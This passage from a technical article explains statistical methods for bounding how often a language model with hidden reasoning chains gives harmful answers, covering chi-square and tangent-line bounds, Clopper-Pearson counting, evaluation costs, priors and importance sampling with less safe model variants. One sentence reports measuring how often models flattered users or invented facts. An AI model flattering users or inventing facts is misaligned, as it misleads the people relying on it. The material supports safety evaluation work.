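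*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a learned proposal for a different purpose. It trains the proposal to find outputs that a reward model scores badly, then trains the language model to make those outputs less likely. In a proof of concept, this gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of bad outputs than other reinforcement learning methods did. Such training can make a model safer without giving an upper bound on the harm that remains.

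### What the posterior sample costs

Rejection sampling needs about 1/p draws on average to produce one exact posterior sample, or about 2,000 answers in the two-chain example. An evaluator who has found one harmful answer in 2,000 draws can already estimate p by counting.

The count also gives a better confidence bound. Suppose the evaluator adds the posterior chain to 999 fresh chains, none of them dangerous. The estimate is 0.0005, and multiplying it by 20 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.01. If the harmful answer was the 2,000th drawn, counting alone gives an upper bound of 0.0015 at the same confidence level. If p were one in a billion, the evaluator would need to draw about a billion answers before starting the likelihood method.

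*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* warns that the harmonic mean estimator is no longer an upper bound when the posterior sample is only approximate, because the sampler may have missed an important part of the posterior. A chain from a guide model that has seen the harmful answer is one such sample. If a guide in the two-chain example wrote only common chains, the supposed upper bound would be 0.000001.

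The model draws a chain and then an answer, so the chain behind any recorded answer is an exact posterior sample for that answer. Suppose a developer's logs contain a conversation in which the model revealed a password, along with the hidden chain. The developer could then use that chain to compute an upper bound on the probability of that exact answer to that prompt, without rejection sampling. This works only if they picked the conversation for its answer and not for anything in the chain. The bound wouldn't cover other wordings or harmful answers that haven't appeared yet.

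A developer can use the same trick to test an evaluation method, by having the model generate ordinary answers, bounding their probabilities from above and below, and checking which estimators come close to those bounds. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* recommends such tests on simulated data as a rough indication of accuracy on real data, with no rigorous guarantee. The indication is even weaker for harmful answers, because an answer that appears in an ordinary sample probably follows from ordinary chains.

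### The chi-square bound

An upper bound that needs no posterior sample comes from squaring the weights. The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never below the square of their average, and the difference between the two is the variance. Since the average weight is p,

p ≤ √(E_q[w(c)²])

In *Variational Inference via χ Upper Bound Minimization*, Dieng, Tran and colleagues (2016) call the logarithm of the right-hand side the χ upper bound, or CUBO. The gap depends on how far the proposal is from the posterior, as measured by the chi-square divergence, which penalises large weights more heavily than the KL divergence does.

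In the two-chain example, sampling chains from the model itself gives a bound of the square root of 0.001 × 0.25, or about 0.016, which is 32 times the true value. A proposal that produces each kind of chain half the time gives a bound of 0.00071, which is only 41% too high.

Raising the weights to any power n above 1, averaging them, and taking the n-th root also gives an upper bound. Dieng and colleagues prove that lowering n never loosens the bound. With n = 1.1, the bound in the two-chain example is 0.00094. At n = 1, the formula is the plain average of the weights, which equals p. As n grows, the bound approaches the largest weight any chain can have, which is 0.5 in this example.

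Dieng and colleagues used the bound mainly to train better proposals. Maximising the ELBO tends to produce a proposal that ignores parts of the posterior. Minimising the chi-square divergence pushes the proposal to cover all of the posterior, because the divergence is infinite if the proposal gives zero probability to some part of it. They also used CUBO and the ELBO together to bound the log-probability of data under a simple statistical model from above and below. On generated data, for which they knew the true value, the gap between the bounds became small after a few training steps.

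A safety evaluator wants a proposal that covers every dangerous chain, but samples from the proposal don't necessarily show whether it does. Suppose a proposal in the two-chain example writes the dangerous chain once in a billion draws. The chi-square bound is then 15.8, which is useless as a bound on a probability, though the evaluator can at least see from it that something is wrong. But a sample of a million chains from this proposal has a 99.9% chance of containing no dangerous chain, in which case the evaluator would calculate a bound of 0.000001.

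Sampling from the model itself causes a milder version of the same error. With 1,000 chains, 37% of runs return 0.000001 and the rest return 0.016 or more. The ordinary average of the estimates is at least p, because the square root of an average square is never below the plain average of the same weights. But the method's users usually work with logarithms, and the average logarithm can be below log p. For runs of 100 chains, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 0.0000028, about 1/180 of p. At 1,000 chains it corresponds to 0.0005, almost exactly p, and at 10,000 to 0.015, close to the value of the formula.

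This error again comes from Jensen's inequality, because the estimate takes the logarithm of a sampled average. The error lowers the estimate, which is harmless for a lower bound but can bring an upper bound below the true value. Dieng and colleagues warn that this may happen if the number of samples is badly chosen. For training, they avoid the problem by minimising the average power of the weights without taking its logarithm. Their estimate of that average is unbiased, although a single run can still miss the dangerous chain.

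### Testing estimated upper bounds on language models

Researchers have recently applied these bounds to diffusion language models, where the hidden variable is the order in which the model fills in tokens. In *TUBE*, Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026) compared several estimated upper bounds using models that generate text in short blocks. A block of four tokens has only 24 possible orders if the model fills in one token at a time, so they could sum over all the orders and check the estimates against the exact value.

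The results are given as perplexity, which falls as the probability of a text rises, so a correct upper bound on the probability gives a perplexity that is too low. On a collection of web text, the exact perplexity for blocks of four was 18.46. The chi-square estimate was 17.50, correctly below this. Two other methods gave 18.55 and 18.76, so their "upper bounds" on the probability were below the true value. Repeating the estimates with different random orders changed them by about 0.01 at most, so an evaluator could not have found the error by checking their consistency. With fewer orders per estimate, the chi-square estimate was also above the exact perplexity in some settings.

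These failures arise because each method applies a logarithm or a ratio to a sampled average. Ivanov and colleagues avoid this by drawing a straight line that touches the logarithm at a chosen point ψ. The line lies above the curve everywhere else, so

log p ≤ log ψ + p/ψ − 1

for any positive ψ, with equality when ψ = p. On the right-hand side, p appears without a logarithm. Replacing it with an unbiased estimate therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the bound. For the blocks of four tokens this gave a perplexity of 17.74.

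Ivanov and colleagues used this bound to show that the block models gave the test text a lower probability than an ordinary left-to-right model (perplexity 17.54) did. Their comparison averaged over roughly 400,000 blocks of text, so errors in individual blocks had a good chance of cancelling out, but a safety claim about one prompt involves no such averaging.

The choice of ψ matters a great deal for rare harm. If the evaluator fixes ψ in advance, the estimate can't be lower than ψ/e, where e is about 2.718, because the estimate of p can't be negative. With ψ = 0.002, every run on the two-chain example returns at least 0.00074, which is guaranteed to be above p only because p is so small in this example. If p were 0.01, a run that missed the dangerous chains would still return 0.00074, which is far too low.

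Ivanov and colleagues got the tightest bounds by estimating ψ from a separate sample of the model's own orders. Suppose an evaluator does this for the two-chain example, with 500 chains to set ψ and another 500 to estimate p. In 37% of runs, neither half contains the dangerous chain, and the result is 0.000001. In another 24%, only the second half contains it. Then ψ is 0.000001, the estimate of p is at least 0.001, and the formula gives a log-probability bound of at least 986 nats, although no log-probability can exceed zero. These very high results keep the average above log p. The bound is therefore valid in expectation, but an evaluator who makes only one run can still get 0.000001, which is below p.

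Wang and colleagues trained diffusion models by lowering an upper bound on the probability of bad answers, using a form of the chi-square bound. According to Ivanov and colleagues, Wang's group noticed that their estimate was biased and that a straight-line version would restore the guarantee, but chose the tighter, biased estimate. That is reasonable in training, where the bound only has to point the model in a useful direction and the developers can measure the resulting accuracy separately, but a safety claim relies on the bound itself as evidence.

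### The chains missing from the sample

When a sample of 1,000 ordinary chains contains no dangerous one, the harmless-answer formula, the chi-square formula and the straight-line formula with an estimated ψ all return 0.000001. The evaluator would get the same 1,000 numbers from a model that has no dangerous chains, so no formula applied to those numbers can distinguish that model from one that has some.

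An upper bound in expectation therefore supports a safety claim only if the evaluator can also limit how far a single run may fall below it. The exact posterior sample does this by giving the run a chain that is known to lead to harm, but it takes about as much work as measuring p directly. The evaluator can instead limit how much the missing chains contribute to p. When the chains come from the model itself, h(c) is at most 1, so the missing chains can't add more to p than their total probability. If 1,000 random draws all missed them, that total can be large only through bad luck, and the evaluator can calculate the probability of that.

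Weights from a proposal have no such limit in general. Under the proposal that produces the dangerous chain once in a billion draws, that chain has a weight of 500,000. A sample that doesn't contain the chain gives no information about this weight.

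## Upper bounds from counting harmful answers

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 answers from a model and a judge finds all of them harmless. If the model's harm probability p were 1%, only about one in 23,000 such samples would contain no harmful answers, so the evaluator can be confident that p is below 1%. The argument uses only the number of runs and the number of harmful answers, without token probabilities or a proposal.

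Counting harmful answers avoids the sum over chains because each complete run draws both a chain and an answer, so the answer is harmful with probability p. A kind of dangerous chain that nobody has thought of is as likely to appear in the evaluation as in normal use on the same prompt. If each run uses new random numbers, the runs are independent, and the number of harmful answers in n runs follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. To bound p for a distribution of prompts, the evaluator draws a new prompt from that distribution for each run.

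### When no answer is harmful

If the harm probability is p, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises. The upper bound u is the value of p at which it has fallen to α, the error rate that the evaluator accepts:

(1 − u)^n = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n)

If the true p is above u, the evaluator had less than an α chance of seeing no harmful answers. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and 1,000 harmless answers give an upper bound of 0.00299. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

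The rule became popular in medicine through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the report is no evidence that the new agent is safer. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advise surgeons to apply the rule to any reported complication rate of zero, provided there were more than 30 patients. With only ten patients, the rule gives 30%, while the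 exact bound is 26%.

When 1,000 chains sampled from the two-chain example all miss the dangerous one, the likelihood formulas give 0.000001. If all 1,000 answers are harmless, counting gives about 0.003, which is a correct upper bound but six times the true value. It is this high because 1,000 draws could easily miss chains with a total probability of 0.1% or 0.2%.

Since n runs can't produce a bound below 3/n, the bound can only be wrong if p is above 3/n. For the two-chain model, an evaluation of fewer than about 5,900 runs therefore never gives a wrong 95% bound. With 10,000 runs, the bound is wrong if at most one answer is harmful, which happens 4% of the time.

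### When some answers are harmful

The same reasoning covers any number of harmful answers. Let F(k; n, p) be the probability of k or fewer harmful answers in n runs:

F(k; n, p) = Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n,i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i)

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n answers are harmful. An evaluator who has counted k harmful answers looks for the value u that makes so low a count just barely plausible:

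F(k; n, u) = α

This u is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. If every answer is harmful, the bound is 1. For small probabilities and large n, it is a fixed number divided by n:

| Harmful answers | 95% upper bound | Bound for 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.00030 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.00047 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.00063 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 0.00078 |

Many statistics programs compute a two-sided interval by default, which gives both a lower and an upper bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end solves the equation with α/2 in place of α. If none of the n answers is harmful, the upper bound is then 3.69/n instead of 3.00/n. Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided intervals at 99% confidence and get an upper bound of 0.000053 from 100,000 harmless answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*,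 use one-sided bounds at 99% and get 0.000046 from the same count. Both numbers are correct, but anyone comparing two models has to check that both evaluators used the same convention.

The bound falls while the answers are harmless and jumps when one is harmful, as Nazeri and colleagues observed in one of their tests. A developer might be tempted to keep going after a bad result until the bound looks better. Suppose the limit and the true p are both 0.001. A developer who commits to 3,000 runs and passes the model only if every answer is harmless will pass it 5% of the time. If the developer extends any failed evaluation to 4,750 runs and then accepts one harmful answer in total, the chance of passing rises to 7.6%, and further extensions raise it more.

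The correct upper bound can depend on why the evaluator stopped sampling. When the only harmful answer is the 2,000th, the upper bound is 0.0024 if the evaluator planned to draw 2,000 answers and 0.0015 if the evaluator planned to stop at the first harmful one. The second bound is calculated from the 1,999 harmless answers that came first.

Published safety results often give only a percentage, but computing an upper bound also requires the number of answers. Suppose a developer states that 99.9% of a model's answers to dangerous prompts were harmless. The 95% upper bound on p is 0.0047 if 1 answer in 1,000 was harmful, 0.0017 if 10 in 10,000 were, and 0.0012 if 100 in 100,000 were. A developer who reports "100% harmless" after 500 answers has shown only that p is below 0.006, at 95% confidence, and the two-chain model would get the same score 78% of the time.

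### The cost of a small bound

The number of runs is inversely proportional to the target. The table is based on a model that writes 10,000 tokens per run, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. The values in the last column are proportional to this price.

| Target for p | Runs with no harmful answer | Runs with one harmful answer | Tokens, if none is harmful | Cost, if none is harmful |
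|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 30 million | $300 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 30 billion | $300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 30 trillion | $300 million |

Anyone can afford to establish a bound of one in a thousand. A bound of one in a million is expensive for a single prompt, though a large developer could pay for it on a few prompts. A cluster that generated a million tokens per second would need nearly a year to establish a bound of one in a billion. These figures don't include judging the answers. Human moderators could label 3,000 answers in a few weeks, but not 3 million, so small bounds in practice depend on an automatic judge.

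Raising the confidence level adds comparatively few runs. The number of clean runs required is 3.00 divided by the target at 95% confidence, 4.61 divided by the target at 99%, and 6.91 divided by the target at 99.9%. This also makes it practical to cover several prompts at once. If an evaluator computes separate 95% bounds for 50 prompts, two or three of them may well be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 50 are right, the evaluator can allow each an error rate of 0.05/50, or 0.1%. A target of 0.001 then takes about 6,900 clean runs per prompt instead of 3,000. Repeating the runs for every prompt adds more, bringing the total to 345,000.

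Drawing each run's prompt at random from the 50 and counting all the harmful answers together would take fewer runs. Three thousand runs with no harmful answers would then bound the average harm probability at 0.001. But if one prompt had a harm probability of 0.05 and the other 49 had a probability of 0, the average would be exactly 0.001, and an attacker who found that one prompt could use it every time.

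Chen and colleagues' tests show how much computing large counts can take. They studied safety detectors, which are language models that label a user's request with one word, safe or unsafe. For each of 50 harmful requests, they made a million copies with randomly altered tokens, repaired each copy with a second model, and counted how often the detector still called the request unsafe. They repeated this for several detectors and several ways of altering the text. All the tests together took roughly two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 GPUs, which are processors for training and running large models.

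Each detector reply was a single word, but a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers. At that length, running 50 prompts a million times each would produce 500 billion tokens and cost $5 million at the price above.

### The chance that an acceptable model passes

A model can be safe enough and still fail the evaluation. The two-chain model has a harm probability of about half of 0.001, so a regulator with that limit should accept it. But if the regulator asks for 3,000 runs with no harm, the model passes with probability

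(1 − 0.000501)^3000 ≈ 0.22

In the other 78% of evaluations, at least one answer is harmful and the upper bound is 0.0016 or more, which is too high for the regulator.

The chance of passing can be worked out before drawing any samples. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use an exact identity for this. They study systems that act only when a prediction seems reliable, for example an agent that either runs a software tool or hands the decision to a person, and they ask how often the available data can certify that the error rate is below a limit. In the notation used here, with T as the limit on p, the identity is

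u ≤ T exactly when F(k; n, T) ≤ α

The right-hand side doesn't contain u, so the evaluator doesn't have to solve for the bound. For a planned number of runs n, they find the largest count k* that satisfies the inequality. The model passes if it gives at most k* harmful answers, which happens with probability F(k*; n, p). Priye and colleagues checked the formula against simulations in 432 settings, and the predicted and simulated pass rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

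For a limit of 0.001 and 95% confidence, the formula gives these pass rates:

| Runs | Largest passing count | Two-chain model passes | Model with p = 0.0001 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 13% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 29% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% | 99.6% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 92% | over 99.9% |

In the second row, the model is less likely to pass even though the evaluator uses more runs. With 4,000 runs the evaluator still can't accept any harmful answers, since accepting one requires about 4,700 runs, so the extra thousand runs only add chances for one to appear. A sensible plan therefore uses the smallest n that allows a given number of harmful answers. About 19,500 runs, with up to 12 harmful answers allowed, give the two-chain model a just over 80% chance of passing. This is more than six times as many runs as the rule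 of three suggests.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as p approaches the limit. A model with p = 0.0009 needs about 600,000 runs for an 80% chance of passing. Priye and colleagues report the same pattern for an error limit of 10%. When 50 groups of cases are certified at once, each group needs 450 examples if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. The number of groups has a smaller effect. At a true error rate of 5%, a group certified alone needs 179 examples, compared with 450 when there are 50 groups.

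All these figures depend on p, which the evaluator doesn't know but can guess from an earlier model or a small pilot. A pilot that influences the design should not also count towards the bound. Priye and colleagues use some data for planning and fresh data for certification. A bad guess then makes the evaluation wasteful or likely to fail, but doesn't make the bound invalid.

Their experiments also show how much a poor guess can reduce the share of traffic certified. A designer may merge small groups so that each has enough data, and the best way to merge them depends on their true error rates. Given those rates, their planner certified 15.7 percentage points more of the traffic than a simple rule that gave each group a similar amount of data. With rates estimated from a limited sample, the gain fell to half a point. It rose to 6 points when they used one part of the planning data to propose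 groupings and another to choose among them.

### Averaging h(c) instead of counting

Counting harmful answers ignores how likely each chain was to lead to one. If the model writes the dangerous chain in the two-chain example and then happens to refuse, the answer counts as harmless, although h(c) was 0.5. An evaluator who can compute h(c) could instead average it over the sampled chains.

The average has less random variation than the count. Each counted answer is either 0 or 1, and its variance has two parts:

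p(1 − p) = Var(h(c)) + E[h(c)(1 − h(c))]

The first part of the variance comes from which chain the model writes, and the second from which answer it gives after that chain. Averaging h(c) removes the second part. In the two-chain example, the variance falls from 0.00050 to 0.00025, so the evaluator needs half as many chains for an equally precise estimate. The reduction is much greater if even the worst chains seldom lead to harm. If h(c) after the rare chain were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the variance would fall by a factor of about 110.

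But even when the estimate is precise, knowing h(c) can't bring the 95% upper bound after a clean sample much below 3/n without further assumptions. Suppose 3,000 chains all have h(c) = 0.000001, so their variance is zero. A second model could behave the same way, except that slightly less than once in a thousand runs it writes a chain with h(c) = 1. This model would produce the same 3,000 values a little more than 5% of the time. If a procedure returned a bound well below 3/n = 0.001 for those values, it would be wrong on this model more than 5% of the time, which is too often for a 95% bound.

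A known maximum for h(c) would lower the upper bound. If no chain could have h(c) above 0.1, the chains missing from the sample could add at most a tenth of their total probability, and the bound after a clean sample would be about 0.3/n. A higher value in the sample would disprove such a maximum, but low values wouldn't establish it, because it also has to hold for chains that nobody has read.

The standard formulas for averages of numbers between 0 and 1 are looser than Clopper-Pearson in this situation. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin that depends only on the sample size:

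p ≤ average + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The margin is large because it has to cover the worst case, in which half the values are 0 and half are 1. An empirical Bernstein bound adapts to the variance V of the sample:

p ≤ average + √(2V · ln(2/α) / n) + 7 · ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

When all the values are nearly the same, V is close to zero and only the last term matters. At 95% confidence that term is about 8.6/n, nearly three times the margin from the rule of three. For the two-chain example, the methods give:

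| Method | 3,000 chains, none dangerous | 1,000,000 chains, 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Counting harmful answers, Clopper-Pearson | 0.0010 | 0.00054 |
| Averaging h(c), Hoeffding | 0.022 | 0.0017 |
| Averaging h(c), empirical Bernstein | 0.0029 | 0.00055 |

The left column is for a sample with no harmful answers, and the right column is for one with 501. When no answer is harmful, Hoeffding's bound needs about 1.5 million chains to reach 0.001, while counting needs 3,000. The Bernstein bound does better, but its larger constants cancel the advantage of the smaller variance, even with a million chains.

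Averaging can give a tighter upper bound than counting when h(c) is small even for the worst chains and the sample is large. If h(c) after the rare chain is 0.01, the harm probability is 0.000011. With ten million chains, the Bernstein bound from averaging is about 0.0000121, and the Clopper-Pearson bound from counting is about 0.0000129. With one million chains, counting still gives a slightly tighter bound.

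Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, turn continuous scores into counts to bound how a classifier scores an input after random noise is added. They count how many scores exceed a threshold and apply Clopper-Pearson, rather than bounding the average score. In one simulation with scores centred on 0.5, the count-based bound had a smaller error with 100 samples than the Bernstein bound on the average had with 250.

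An evaluator could treat h(c) in the same way by choosing a threshold τ in advance and counting the chains above it. Chains below the threshold add at most τ to p, and those above it add at most their total probability, so

p ≤ τ + Pr(h(c) > τ)

With τ = 0.00001 and a million chains from the two-chain model, the bound is 0.00106. This is about twice p because the formula treats every dangerous chain as certain to cause harm, although only half of them do. The method is still useful when harmful answers are hard to judge but h(c) is easy to read, as it is for a one-token answer.

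For long answers, an evaluator has to estimate h(c) by drawing several answers after each chain. This takes fewer tokens than drawing new chains. If a chain takes 10,000 tokens and an answer 500, ten answers per chain use 43% more tokens than one answer does and reduce the variance in the two-chain example by 45%. The ten answers aren't independent trials, though, because they share a chain. Suppose one in 200 of a model's chains always leads to a harmful answer and the rest never do. An evaluator who draws 300 chains and ten answers after each will see no harmful answers 22% of the time. Applying the rule of three to all 3,000 answers would then give an upper bound of 0.001, a fifth of the true probability. The correct sample size is the number of chains, which gives a bound of 0.01.

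### Using prior knowledge

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the results. The 95% bound is the value that p falls below with probability 95%, given the prior and the data. Unlike the 95% in a confidence bound, this probability applies to the particular model under test, but its accuracy depends on the prior.

A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n harmless answers, it gives a 95% bound of about 3/(n + 1), so it has the same effect as one extra harmless answer. In the contrast agent example, Winkler and colleagues compare a bound of 0.017857 from the uniform prior with 0.017964 from the rule of three.

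Winkler and colleagues show that, despite this agreement, the prior matters a great deal when there are no events. Statisticians use several other priors meant to express ignorance, and some of these put more weight on values near 0 and 1. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, gives a bound of about 1.9/n, or 0.00064 after 3,000 harmless answers. Others in the same family give bounds arbitrarily close to zero. All of them also give p a one-half probability of being above 0.5, which hardly anyone would believe about a new contrast agent or a model with safety training.

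Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior that reflects the evaluator's actual beliefs. For the new contrast agent, they use a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and which gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% given by the rule of three.

Most of that reduction comes from the prior. The distribution they fitted to their two assumptions also implies a roughly two-thirds chance, before any patient has received the new agent, that its risk is below one in a million, although neither assumption concerns risks that small. A regulator who didn't share this belief would have no reason to accept the reduced bound.

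The same difficulty arises when a developer counts an earlier model's harmless answers as evidence about its successor. Suppose the earlier model gave 3,000 harmless answers and the new model gives another 3,000. If the developer treats all 6,000 as coming from the new model, the bound is 0.000499. If the new model is the two-chain model and its dangerous chain appeared during the latest training, this bound is slightly too low, and the earlier answers contained no information about that chain.

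Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in a further calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false alarm rate below 0.023%. Using that figure in Bayes' rule gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the false alarm rate gives about 5%. The higher false alarm rate makes a real illness seem less likely. A developer would make the same mistake by using an upper bound on a safety monitor's false alarm rate to decide whether to investigate an alarm.

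Combining bounds can also make them far too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a judge checks 3,000 answers for ten kinds of harm and finds none. Adding the ten separate bounds of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.01 for harm of any kind. Counting an answer as harmful if it shows any of the ten kinds gives a bound of 0.001 from the same data.

Engineers debated the limits of such evidence long before language models, because the software in aircraft and other critical systems has to fail extremely rarely. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing can't establish the reliability such software needs, because it would take far too long. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to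 run it for 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. The paper also found that models that predict future reliability from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults would still require too much testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addresses the same problem for computers whose failure could have severe consequences.

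A record of harmless answers is weak evidence that a much longer series of future answers will also be harmless. With a uniform prior, the probability that n harmless answers will be followed by another n harmless answers is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. After 3,000 harmless answers, there is therefore about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will all be harmless, and about a 1% chance that the next 300,000 will be.

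Ladkin (2005), who cites Butler and Finelli, recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Developers of language models have one advantage over aircraft engineers, because they can run thousands of copies at once and finish a test of three million answers in days. But a widely used model may give billions of answers, and a 95% bound of one in a million would allow a thousand harmful answers in every billion. A bound a thousand times lower would take a thousand times as many runs, unless the evaluator samples from a second model that produces harm more often and corrects for the difference.

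## Estimating harm too rare to observe

Developers often have a less safe variant of the model they plan to release, such as a version with less safety training. The variant may answer most dangerous prompts harmfully, so a few hundred samples contain many harmful answers. Several recent methods use these answers, or the model's internal activations, to estimate the harm probability p with far fewer samples than would be needed to estimate it by counting harmful answers. Nearly all produce an estimate rather than an upper bound, and for the rarest harm the estimate is often too low.

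### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws complete outputs, each made up of a chain and an answer, from a proposal q instead of from the target, the model under test. A judge labels the answers, and each harmful output counts in proportion to how much likelier it is under the target than under the proposal:

estimate = (1/n) Σ_i H(a_i) · π(c_i,a_i|x) / q(c_i,a_i|x)

H(a_i) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If a harmful output is a thousand times less likely under the target than under the proposal, it adds one thousandth to the count. The proposal generates both the chain and the answer, so the estimate covers harmful answers in any wording.

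The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target can. This is called the support condition. An output that the proposal can't produce never appears in the sample, so its probability is missing from the average.

Suppose a variant of the model in the two-chain example writes the rare chain half the time, with h(c) unchanged for both chains. Each harmful output that contains the rare chain then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A sample of 500 outputs contains about 125 of these, which gives an estimate of 125 × 0.002/500, or 0.0005, typically within about 8% of the true value. Counting harmful answers from the original model would require about 330,000 answers for the same precision.

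Suppose instead that the variant never writes the rare chain and gives the harmful answer after 90% of common chains. About 450 of the 500 outputs are then harmful, each with a weight of about 0.0000011, and the estimate is 0.000001. This is 500 times too low, even though repeated runs agree to within a few per cent and each produces hundreds of harmful answers. This variant breaks the support condition, but a variant that wrote the rare chain once in a million draws would satisfy it and still give an estimate of 0.000001 in nearly every run.

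### Tests on 313 harmful requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five instruction-following models. They first sent each model 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around its safety training, and used a trained classifier to count the harmful answers. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

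| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request.

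For each request, the researchers then drew 1,000 outputs from a less safe proposal and compared the importance sampling estimate with the count from 10,000 target outputs. The two agreed for most requests. Overall, importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 0.0001. The researchers also used the method on harmless prompts to measure how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts. It was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarest behaviour.

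These comparisons can't show whether the method underestimates very rare harm. If 10 of the 10,000 reference answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, so the reference value itself could be off by a factor of two. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. According to the table, that removes about 82% of the requests for Olmo 3 and 73% for Phi-4. The method therefore passed its test on requests where counting was also feasible, which is only weak evidence that it works when p is one in a million.

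Some published estimates are far below anything 10,000 samples could confirm. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5 7B. The zero must be too low, because a model sampled at temperature 1 gives every possible text some probability. Without a reference value, nobody knows how far off it is. A reworded version of the same request had an estimated harm probability of 0.14 on Qwen2.5 7B.

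The researchers' method of choosing a proposal doesn't protect against missing routes either. For each model, they tried many candidates on a tenth of the requests. They kept the one that gave the highest probability to the harmful outputs found in this trial, with each output weighted by its probability under the target. Harmful outputs that no candidate wrote didn't affect the choice.

### The smallest upper bound it can support

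An evaluator can guard against gaps in the variant by drawing a share α of the outputs from the target itself. (Here α is a sampling share, not an error rate as in the last section.) If y stands for a whole output and v for the variant's distribution, the proposal is

q(y) = α · π(y) + (1 − α) · v(y)

This proposal always meets the support condition. Since q(y) is never less than α · π(y), no weight can exceed 1/α.

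Now suppose that the target can produce some harmful outputs that the variant never produces, and that their total probability under the target is m. Each draw finds one of them with probability αm, so the chance that n draws miss them all is

(1 − αm)^n ≈ e^(−αmn)

This chance is 5% when αmn is about 3, which means that harmful outputs with a total probability of

m ≈ 3/(αn)

can stay out of sight in one run out of twenty. The formula is the rule of three, applied to the αn outputs that come from the target. With α = 0.5 and n = 500, m is 0.012. The estimate from the same run could be 0.0001, because it includes only the harmful outputs that turned up.

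As with counting, a better formula can't remove this limit, because a model whose unseen harmful outputs had a total probability of 0.011 would produce a run like this one more than 5% of the time. With the same number of draws, counting gives a tighter upper bound of 0.006 when all 500 answers from the target are harmless. The 250 outputs from the variant make the estimate more precise but don't tighten the worst-case bound.

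In the two-chain example, one option is to sample from a half-and-half mixture of the target and the variant that never writes the rare chain. In 88% of runs with 500 outputs, no harmful answer follows a rare chain, and the estimate is 0.000001. In the other 12%, at least one does, and each such answer has a weight of 2 and adds 0.004 to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over all runs, but in each run it is either 500 times too low or at least eight times too high. An empirical Bernstein bound, adjusted for weights of up to 2, is a valid upper confidence bound for this design, but with 500 outputs it is never below about 0.034 at 95% confidence.

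A smaller upper bound requires knowledge about the variant. If every harmful output were at least 10,000 times as likely under the variant as under the target, p could be at most a ten-thousandth of the variant's own harm probability, which the evaluator can bound by counting. But this condition must hold even for harmful outputs nobody has seen, and it fails even for the useful variant that writes the rare chain half the time. That variant writes the common chain only half as often as the target does, so the few harmful answers that follow the common chain are half as likely under the variant. The upper bound on p is then twice the variant's harm probability of 0.25, or 0.5.

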